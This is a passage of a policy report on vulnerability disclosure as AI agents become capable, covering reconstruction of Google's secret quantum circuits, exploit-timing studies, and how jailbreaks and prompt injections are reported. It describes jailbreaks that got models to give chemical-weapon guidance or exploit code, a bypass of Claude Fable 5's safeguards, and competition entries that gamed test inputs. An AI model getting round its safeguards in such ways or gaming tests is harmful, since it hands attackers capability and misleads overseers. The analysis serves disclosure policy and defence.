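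The team acknowledged that the proof revealed that the circuit does point addition with ordinary arithmetic, in a form that a quantum computer can run in reverse, and that it processes many bits at a time by looking up precomputed points in a table. Neither fact was surprising, since recent designs generally did both. Google also published exact targets and a program that could score any attempt, which were more useful to a competitor.

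### A forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in the checking program to produce a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*). The new proof's stated totals were 1,164 qubits, compared with 1,175 in Google's smaller circuit, and no Toffoli gates, compared with at least two million. One bug let a circuit keep its Toffoli gates from being counted, and another let it perform operations that are impossible on a quantum computer.

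Google fixed the bugs. Its scientific claims were unaffected, and the forgery did not expose the circuits. But anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust the program that checks it. Before the fix, a hoaxer could have "proved" an imaginary breakthrough and frightened cryptocurrency holders, which is what Google wanted the proof to prevent. Trail of Bits found the bugs because Google had released the program with good documentation, so a disclosure that kept the circuits secret still depended on making the program public.

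The company also worked out that Google's improvement probably lay in the division that point addition requires. A common way of doing this division would need about 512 extra qubits to keep every step reversible, so a circuit using that method could reach Google's figures only by avoiding the overhead.

### Two months to a matching circuit

At the beginning of June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria described complete circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). They use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He also released the code.

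The key idea came from a paper that Google researchers had published in late 2025 about a different quantum algorithm. Euclid's algorithm, the usual starting point for this kind of division, makes a long series of simple choices, such as whether to halve a number or swap two of them. Earlier circuits used it to calculate an inverse and then multiplied by the result. The new method runs through the choices once, records them in a compact list, and replays the list on other numbers, which saves memory and several multiplications.

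Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. But the two papers are dated about two months apart, or 63 days according to Ivezic (2026) in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

Schrottenloher was unusually well placed to reconstruct the circuits. According to Ivezic, he had already co-written the design with the fewest qubits, though it needed about 1,000 times as many gates. His success is therefore weak evidence that many people could have rebuilt the attack. How many could have done so stopped mattering once he published his reconstruction in full, following his field's normal practice of making results reproducible.

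### What people and agents added

A few days before Schrottenloher's paper appeared, the blockchain company Eigen Labs opened a public competition to reduce the computing resources needed for point addition. Participants could copy and improve one another's circuits, and a program based on Google's test method scored each attempt. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 people and their agents produced over 400 accepted submissions in about eight weeks.

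| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 3.17 billion |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.70 billion |
| ECDSA.Fail, starting circuit (May) | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
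| ECDSA.Fail, best score by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| The same circuit, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |
| ECDSA.Fail, later record | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |

The July score is half of Google's best, but that comparison overstates the competition's improvement. The competition's circuits add a point that is known in advance, whereas a full attack in Google's style has to look the point up in a table. The adapted version includes the lookup, and its product is still about a third below Google's. By Schrottenloher's accounting, both his figures and Google's leave out the lookup, so the true gap may be larger.

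The agents do not seem to have found the key idea themselves. Using the older method of division, participants reduced the circuit from 2,715 qubits to about 2,000, still far above Google's 1,175. Long and colleagues found no submission that used the record-and-replay method before Schrottenloher published it. Participants then adopted and refined the method, reaching 1,168 qubits. But his paper came out only days after the competition began, when few people had joined and their agents had poor tools for searching the literature. The agents might have found the idea themselves with another month.

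Agents were much better at developing the idea once they had it. People mostly chose what to try and noticed when a search had stalled, while agents wrote and tested the changes. Of the 400 accepted changes that Long and colleagues classified, 244 mainly removed redundant work and only two replaced one algorithm with another. Yet the later record came from a workflow in which an agent helped combine two published ideas into a new method of division, much as the agents in the Claudini study made progress by recombining public work.

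Some of the improvement was not real. About one in 20 accepted changes did little more than alter the circuit trivially to get a more favorable set of test inputs. The best July circuit passed all 9,024 tests but failed on 0.19% of 100,000 fresh inputs. If that rate held throughout a full attack, about 5% of attempts would fail, which would matter little to an attacker who could try again.

Nobody ran a similar competition without agents, so there is no way to tell how far people would have got on their own. The competition also does not show whether an agent could have regenerated Google's circuits in March. Someone could test this by giving a model trained before June 2026 Google's announcement and the papers available at the time, then checking whether it connects them.

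### Gidney's case for open publication

When Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney congratulated him and concluded, "We should just publish openly." The team had not expected its secret to last the year, because its own earlier paper had revealed the main idea. Circuits for different purposes use the same adders and multipliers, so keeping one improvement secret means keeping others secret too.

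This is probably the best explanation of what happened, but it applies only to attacks whose ingredients are already public. Google could also have withheld the earlier paper, but that would have deprived people who wanted faster multiplication for harmless purposes. A researcher considering secrecy should therefore check what their published work reveals before announcing anything.

Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. Aaronson had predicted this when Google made its announcement, and a commenter on his post recalled a withheld attack from 2017 that somebody else reconstructed within a week. The timing of the Google case fits the argument, since the multiplication method had been public for at least four months without anyone publishing a comparable elliptic-curve circuit, and Schrottenloher published one within two months of the announcement. But he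 may have started before the announcement, and one interval before it and one after are very little evidence. The argument also supports saying nothing as much as it supports publishing everything. If Google had said nothing, defenders would not have learned that the attack now needed only a tenth of the resources.

Gidney's third argument is that secrecy draws attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks an intriguing secret could multiply the number of people working on a problem by 100. He names a public point-addition challenge as a direct result of the paper. However, Schrottenloher matched the circuits without help from the people the secret attracted. Secrecy may have attracted more people, but a fully open paper on a more efficient way to break Bitcoin would surely have drawn people too. They would have had less work to do, because they would have started from Google's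 circuit instead of one with more than three times the product.

The remaining objection is that a zero-knowledge proof identifies someone worth threatening for the circuit. Gidney thinks it would be idiotic to announce sole possession of a much more efficient attack once quantum computers could run it. This was hardly a danger in 2026, when a stolen circuit had no immediate use, but it would be serious later. Readers can check the proof without trusting its author, so the holder could publish it anonymously, but would then get no credit for the discovery.

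Neither Gidney's arguments nor the Google case shows how often secrecy fails, because attacks that researchers successfully withhold without announcing them can't be counted. Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, expects the best algorithms to go unpublished from now on, according to *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"*. Several groups have since published more efficient circuits, including the ECDSA.Fail team, to which Drake also belongs, but these publications don't show how many other researchers have stopped publishing.

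### What a two-month delay is worth

A two-month delay can matter a great deal when the fix is quick. If Google had withheld details of a flaw that a vendor could patch in three weeks, including distribution, the vendor would have finished long before Schrottenloher's paper appeared, and the delay would have counted as a success.

Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes years. Google's own timetable runs to 2029, so two months is about a twentieth of the time it has allowed itself. A draft from the US standards agency would disallow the old public-key methods only after 2035. Cryptocurrency communities also have to agree on new rules before their members can move their coins. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoin may be vulnerable and dormant, including some that can't be moved because the owners have lost their keys.

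The delay also prevented no attacks, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits. In the illustrative model, the harms from publication and from secrecy are both close to zero until such a machine exists. Secrecy could have protected people only if it had lasted until then and attackers had found nothing as good in the meantime.

They would have had many designs to choose from. Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (2026) reports that in October a point-addition circuit with 893 qubits stayed within Google's published limit on Toffoli gates. Guang and colleagues cite a design for the full attack whose product is a little over half of Google's. They also show how to split the attack into 102 shorter runs. This takes almost nine times as much work in total, but each run is about a quarter of the size, so a less reliable machine could complete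 it.

Open publication helped defenders who use curves other than secp256k1 estimate their own risk. Google proved its figures only for secp256k1, but Schrottenloher also gave the Toffoli gate count for curves over any prime of the same size, which is about 50% higher. Ivezic adds that defenders can rely on the published figures because anyone can inspect the circuits, although Google's corrected proof had already provided much of that assurance.

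## What records of real attacks show

Google's circuits can't harm anyone until someone builds a large enough quantum computer, but attackers have exploited software flaws for decades, and security companies have recorded these attacks. If attackers use agents as effectively as researchers did in the Firefox and Windows tests, attacks should now follow disclosure sooner or exploit more flaws. The main public records, which run to July 2026, show no clear acceleration. Older records suggest that publication made attacks happen sooner long before agents existed, though it is hard to say how much sooner.

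### Attacks before and after disclosure

Most attacks on a secret flaw go unnoticed at the time. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found some of them afterwards using the antivirus company Symantec's records of programs downloaded by 11 million computers. The records included programs that nobody had yet recognised as malicious, so once Symantec learned that a file exploited a particular flaw, the researchers could look up when the file first appeared.

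"Before We Knew It" (2012) identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Eleven were not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Part of that increase may arise because the researchers counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure but detections by antivirus software afterwards. Antivirus software recognises an attack more easily once the flaw is public. The number of attacks is also a poor guide to harm. Stuxnet, a worm built to attack industrial control systems, used one of the 18 flaws while it was still secret.

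The increase also reflects everything that became public at about the same time, which usually included a patch. Researchers therefore can't use it to estimate the effect of announcing a flaw without publishing the exploit.

### Full disclosure compared with private reporting

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) compared flaws that researchers had published immediately with flaws they had first reported privately. The study used alerts from attack-detection systems at 960 firms. Ransbotham and Mitra's article for LSE Business Review puts the number of alerts at 2.4 billion, and Siddharth Bhattacharya's course summary dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

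Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached slightly more firms, but they also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra think this is because defenders had put countermeasures in place earlier. The total number of attacks was slightly lower in the 2013 paper and about the same in a later version. On Schneier's graph of danger over time, full disclosure moved the curve to the left but didn't change the area under it much.

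However, an alert records an attempt, which may fail. Early attempts are more likely to succeed because fewer firms are protected, so the same number of attempts could do more harm under full disclosure. Researchers also don't choose at random which flaws to publish immediately. They may publish a flaw immediately because the vendor ignored them or because attacks had already begun, and either circumstance could itself mean earlier attacks.

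The later version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), adds that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders. If that still holds, publishing a flaw without warning is riskier in 2026, when people are reporting many flaws, than it was in a quiet year.

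Another study of security alerts suggests that private reporting delays attacks but doesn't prevent them. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) looked at programmes that pay researchers for flaws and so give them a reason not to publish immediately. Attackers were just as likely to exploit flaws reported through these programmes as other flaws, but they took longer to do so, and the flaws caused fewer alerts overall.

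### The effect of published exploit code

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, has studied exploit code separately from other kinds of disclosure. Kenna Security, which sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, supplied data and commissioned the two later reports used here. The first report in the series, *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018), found that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code existed for it. Detected attacks rose fivefold when the code came out.

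Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covers nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, and the attacks affected six times as many organizations. When code appeared before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first.

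Publishing exploit code before a patch was available didn't seem to help defenders. Organizations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 days for others. Detection rules also tended to arrive later, which counts against McKee's argument that publishing code gets rules to defenders sooner, although the data are from before AI models could write such rules.

All these comparisons share a weakness. Flaws with public exploit code differ from other flaws, and researchers and attackers may simply prefer the same ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 flaws are easy to exploit and worth exploiting. Researchers publish code for 47 of these and attackers exploit 28, with neither group influencing the other. Among the remaining 900, researchers publish code for 18 and attackers exploit 9. Altogether, 6.5% of the flaws have public code, attackers exploit 3.7%, and about 1.3%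 are in both groups.

Those are the percentages Cyentia found. I chose the numbers to match, but they show that attackers could be eight times as likely to exploit flaws that have public code as flaws that don't, even if publishing the code had no effect.

The five-fold jump is harder to explain this way, because it compares attacks before and after the code was published. But half of all exploits appear within two weeks of a flaw being published, when patches and detection rules are also being released. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* raises the possibility that published code helps defenders notice attacks that were already happening.

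Cyentia tested this idea and rejected it, partly because less than 0.2% of all attack activity fell on the first day that a detection rule was available. That is weak evidence, because if attacks had occurred at a constant rate over the two years Cyentia charted, about 0.14% would have fallen on any one day.

Publishing exploit code probably increases attacks, since it saves attackers work, but these studies don't establish whether the increase is closer to 10% or 15-fold. The evidence is clearer that attackers often manage without it, as nearly two thirds of the flaws they exploited had no known public exploit code.

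### More flaws in 2026, but no faster attacks

Lbath and colleagues examined whether these patterns had changed since agents became capable. Besides the doubling in newly published flaws since 2025, they found that the monthly total nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated critical or high also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, so the additional flaws were not mainly trivial.

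It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool. The number of records from vendors about their own software grew 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for records from third parties such as bug bounty programmes. Much of the increase may therefore come from companies searching their own code.

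Lbath and colleagues used CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited to study how quickly attacks followed. CISA adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their public record, the median delay was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed between 24% and 30% of each year's entries on or before the day the record appeared. Neither figure showed a trend.

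Public exploit code came out later in 2026, with a median delay of 5 days, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. If the first attackers had been waiting for public code, their attacks should have come later too. This comparison is only suggestive, because the flaws with public code and the flaws in CISA's catalogue are different groups.

These results are good evidence against a sudden, general acceleration in the first half of 2026, but they may not reflect other changes. The median was already so short that agents could cut it by only a few days. It also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it would stay the same if agents helped attackers exploit twice as many flaws at the same speed.

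The 2026 attack figures also cover only flaws published by mid-July, because Lbath and colleagues wanted at least 104 days to observe attacks on each flaw. By that cutoff, selected organizations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, but Z.ai had not yet released the open-weight GLM-5.3.

### An average delay below zero

Figures from Google's security company Mandiant seem to show the opposite. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that in 2025 the first known attack came, on average, seven days before the patch. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024.

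The number is negative because an attack that begins before the patch counts as a negative delay. If attackers start exploiting four flaws 5 days after their patches and a fifth 55 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days, even though only one attack began before a patch. Mandiant takes its figure to mean that attacks routinely begin before a patch exists, but a mean of −7 doesn't show how often this happens, because a few long-running secret attacks can lower it substantially. The longest that Bilge and Dumitras found lasted about 30 months, which would lower the mean for 100 flaws by about 9 days.

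Agents can't explain most of the decline in Mandiant's mean from 63 days to −7. Lbath and colleagues point out that it had already fallen to 5 days by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. That accounts for 58 of the 70 days. The negative figures suggest that attackers find some flaws on their own. They aren't evidence of the patch-to-exploit speed measured in laboratories, because attackers can't have built an exploit from a patch that didn't exist yet.

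The report's figures also come from an unusual sample, Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks. Espionage groups often go after routers and other network devices that lack the usual monitoring software, and they probably use more zero-days than ordinary criminals do.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found no similar shift. Lbath and colleagues cite its report on the first half of 2026, in which the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure was flat. Both companies could be right, because the mean can fall while the share of flaws attacked early stays the same. In the five-flaw example, the mean would have been −1 instead of −7 if the one early attack had begun 25 days before the patch instead of 55, but the share would still have been one in five. Even with a flat share, the number of flaws exploited early rises if the total rises.

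### Why attacks may not have sped up

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Defenders may have absorbed the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using agents at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. The table splits the second explanation into several possibilities because they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
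|---|---|---|
| Attackers lack the skill or money to use agents | Less skilled groups attack more new flaws as cheap, capable models spread | Which groups attack each flaw, and when |
| Attackers already have enough exploits | The number of exploited flaws stays flat even as models improve, and exploit prices fall | Counts of exploited flaws and prices on underground markets |
| The records miss the new attacks | Investigators later find many attacks from 2026 that nobody noticed | Stored logs and files, searched again in later years |
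| Defenders have kept up | Attempts increase, but successful break-ins do not | Attempts on decoy servers, compared with break-ins at real firms |
| The effects have not arrived yet | Attackers exploit flaws published from August 2026 onwards sooner, or exploit more of them | CISA's catalogue in early 2027 |

Some attackers can clearly use AI agents to break into systems. Lbath and colleagues cite a September report by the company Gambit Security about agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target, but they found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to agents.

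Cost may still hold others back. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that exploits on an underground market cost between $150 and $8,000, and that attackers used the expensive ones less widely. Each successful Firefox attack by GLM-5.3 cost $1,000 and each Windows exploit by Mythos Preview cost $2,000, both within that range. Using an agent may therefore be no cheaper than buying an exploit already for sale, though an agent can produce exploits that nobody is selling.

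Many attackers may not need new exploits. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, so old exploits still work in many places. Attackers do still use exploits, which were the most common way into the networks Mandiant investigated that year.

The records miss some attacks. Bilge and Dumitras found 11 zero-days that nobody had recognised, but missed 24 that Symantec's analysts knew about. The records have always been incomplete, though, so missed attacks explain the lack of change only if the records now miss a larger share of them. That could happen if agents write a new exploit for each target, because detection rules based on earlier attacks might not match it.

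The evidence on whether defenders have kept up is mixed. Mosk found that the share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds at the firms with early access to Mythos Preview, although the number exploited did not change. Across the industry, vendors did not get faster at fixing flaws reported to them. If defenders did keep up, they probably did so by finding flaws before attackers did.

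A lag is the simplest explanation, and the records contain no evidence against it. By mid-February 2027, all flaws published from August, when GLM-5.3 came out, through October will have had at least 104 days to attract attacks. Repeating Lbath and colleagues' analysis at that point would cover the first three months in which anyone could download a model that capable.

### The second attacker and the hundredth

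Most of these statistics record only the first attack on each flaw, so they miss the less capable attackers who come later, who are the ones withholding mainly stops. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards. A record of first attacks would leave out those three groups.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) shows how attacks spread before agents could write exploits. Attackers exploited 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019. Attacks on three quarters of the 473 reached fewer than one in 11,000 organizations, and attacks on about 6% reached more than one in 100. Attacks took about two and a half months to reach half of their eventual spread, while defenders typically fixed half of their vulnerable machines within a month of the patch.

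If agents let less skilled attackers rebuild exploits, those two and a half months should shrink, and attacks on more flaws should reach one in 100 organizations, even if the first attack comes no sooner. Companies that monitor many networks already have the data to check this. They would need to compare flaws with and without public exploit code. Attacks should spread faster on both kinds if attackers are using agents to rebuild exploits instead of relying on published code. If agents are only helping attackers use what others have published, the speedup should appear mainly on flaws with public code.

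## How jailbreaks are reported and published

Public catalogues record which software flaws attackers have used and when. Outsiders know much less about jailbreaks, because many reports go privately to the model's developer, and some developers require the finder to stay silent even after a fix. That silence is harder to justify when AI agents can easily regenerate attacks, except where the model's answer would itself be dangerous to publish.

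### Why software norms fit badly

Coordinated disclosure works best when a vendor can permanently remove a flaw. Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that gets a model to help with a cyberattack, and the developer trains a filter to recognise it. If an agent then writes 200 variations and 30 of them work, the developer has blocked the original prompt without fixing the weakness.

When a developer fixes a model on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once, so publishing the prompt afterwards gives attackers little help with that model. But the prompt may still work on other companies' models and on copies of open-weight models, which nobody can recall. A publication date that is safe for one company can therefore be too early for another.

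The harm from a jailbreak also depends on what the model helps with. The same trick might get rude jokes from one model and a working exploit from another. For example, Google (2023) would not pay for a harmful answer already available online.

Potential victims can also do less with news of a jailbreak. The document server's clients could have moved their files, but someone whom a criminal might attack with a jailbroken model usually can't prepare by reading about the jailbreak. In the illustrative model, P is therefore close to or above S, so publishing before a fix makes sense mainly as a way to hurry the developer.

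### From advance notice to bounties

Jailbreak researchers at first followed the software custom of telling developers about a flaw before publishing it. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published an algorithm for generating text strings that get several companies' models to answer requests they should refuse. They had told the developers beforehand, so the companies had time to block the strings in the paper. But anyone could run the algorithm again to get new ones, and the agents in the Claudini study later improved on attacks of this kind.

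A year later, no technology company had a formal way to pay outsiders for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic then began inviting researchers to look for *universal jailbreaks*, single techniques that unlock many kinds of forbidden answer. (Longpre and colleagues use "universal" differently, for flaws that work on other companies' models, which a universal jailbreak need not do.) OpenAI was slower to pay. Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that grades AI developers, lists OpenAI's program as a one-off offer of early access for safety researchers, with no payments announced.

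### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

Five leading US developers now pay for software flaws but handle jailbreaks separately. Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from the company's bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. OpenAI (2026) excludes them from its public safety bounty but runs private campaigns on particular harms. Meta wants reports about its language models only if they concern privacy or security, such as a way to extract training data. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has jailbreak reports emailed to its safety team.

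*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is this report's source for the terms of Anthropic's two specialised programmes. Rich Barton-Cooper has found and reported jailbreaks independently, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

| Developer and type of jailbreak | Where the report goes | Terms |
|---|---|---|
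| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Claude Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone, unpaid | No confidentiality agreement. The finder may tell other developers, and may publish at a time agreed with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Confidential even after a fix, unless Anthropic consents |
| Anthropic, other | Email | Unclear. For software flaws, the finder must wait for written confirmation before publishing |
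| OpenAI, biological harm | Bounty for accepted applicants, $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside its products | No bounty and no promise of action |
| Meta | General feedback channels | No bounty |
| SpaceXAI | Email | No bounty |

The confidentiality terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. An exceptional software flaw can now earn more than three times as much, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

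Google leaves jailbreaks out of its reward programme because it thinks the programme is the wrong format for problems with a model's content, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme is meant to attract security and abuse reports and pay for them promptly, and Google says that fixing content problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right, slow repair is a reason for a longer deadline, but it doesn't explain why the finder should have to use a thumbs-down button, which has no room to describe how the jailbreak works.

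Reporting a jailbreak by email can be just as ineffective. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's predecessor a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Researchers who get no answer may go to the press. In July the security company Mindgard described a jailbreak of SpaceXAI's model Grok that produced sexual and violent images (Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026)). SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard had a video of it working that weekend and said that repeated attempts can succeed. If a prompt works 5% of the time, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, so a few refusals don't show that a developer has fixed a jailbreak.

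### Legal protection

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and companies' promises not to take legal action may not cover it. Anthropic and Meta both make such promises, which don't bind prosecutors. Anthropic's covers people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith and follow its security policy, but that policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a researcher can't be sure the promise applies. Meta's covers people who report security issues and comply with its bounty terms, and Meta decides at its own discretion whether they have complied.

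Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten AI bills, four of them already law, from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but they also don't protect good-faith research that uses a frontier model. Connecticut comes closest by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization. That helps a tester who has the system owner's permission, but people who probe a company's model for jailbreaks often don't have it.

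Disclose.io expects the bills to affect research indirectly, because a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks would give developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is a prediction, and developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed.

### The case for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly exaggerate when they say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that could help with weapons. Anyone can report one to Anthropic by email, and 0DIN's *Program Scope* describes a Mozilla bounty that pays $500 to $15,000 for flaws in AI models and applications, including jailbreaks. But an emailed report comes with no deadline, no agreed right to publish and no guarantee that the right team will read it.

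Their objection to permanent confidentiality is stronger. While a jailbreak still works, a confidentiality agreement is useful because it keeps the method from criminals. After the fix, it mainly keeps the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. It may also stop the finder from warning other developers whose models still have the same weakness. Anthropic's security policy already lets researchers report similar software flaws to other organizations, so allowing this for every kind of jailbreak would be a small change.

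Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own products, often by rules that outsiders can't see. A developer that advertises its safeguards has a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. They suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear that a written record would help someone sue them. This is plausible, but they give no example.

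They want developers to publish their grading rules, accept reports all year and limit confidentiality to full prompts and harmful answers. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report by one standard, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. After the embargo, the finder could publish and take credit. Participating developers would pay for the bounties, and the clearing house would publish how often each model's safeguards fail and how quickly its developer repairs them.

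Notifying all developers at the same time matters more when agents can easily regenerate attacks. If one developer hears in March and another in June, attackers have three months to find the same weakness in the second developer's model. But a store of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves, and embargoes on software flaws have often failed when many organizations shared the secret. The clearing house could reduce the risk by keeping the most dangerous answers itself and giving each developer only what it needs to reproduce the problem.

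### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, could do part of this work. They compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Nine of the 12 allowed public disclosure, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Many researchers who study AI flaws did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

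A reporter using FLARE-AI first classifies the problem, which determines the questions that follow. The tool then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format. The reporter can download the report and handle it privately, or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. CERT/CC is a partner, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped develop the tool.

This saves the reporter work, but it can't make a company read the report or act on it. It also doesn't settle how serious a jailbreak is, which the US government and Anthropic disagreed about sharply in June.

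### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later the US government restricted foreigners' access to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

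Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere, and suspending the model did not protect anyone from it.

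Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but one outside expert agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report on the jailbreak and told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had sent her the report but was not paying her.

The company still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before. That rate doesn't show how many new variants of the technique would get through, which is what matters if an agent can write them easily.

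### Grading severity

The dispute might have been shorter if the government and the company had agreed in advance on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic is now drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Ordinary tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts can work much faster |
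| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The sum determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always level 0. The assessor can raise the level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

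Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be level 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall even if nobody fixes it. One that let Fable 5 write browser exploits would have scored higher in June than after August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to write them.

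This score applies Shevlane and Dafoe's test of whether the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway. That is a sensible basis for grading, but the draft handles regeneration badly because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores 0 for discoverability, even if an agent could find it again in an hour. A better test would be whether an agent can find it again from the published literature, as researchers could with a new attack algorithm.

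The scale also covers only cyberattacks, and developers would still grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want similar ones for other catastrophic risks and an independent expert to hear appeals.

### Reporting a class of weakness

The sharpest argument against private reporting concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text that gets an agent reading it to act on the attacker's behalf. mbgsec's April 2025 blog post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that reporting each successful prompt to the vendor protects nobody, because someone will find another, often on the day the vendor blocks the first. It recommends that people treat such prompts like malware and share them quickly, and save private reports for mistakes in how a vendor has designed an agent.

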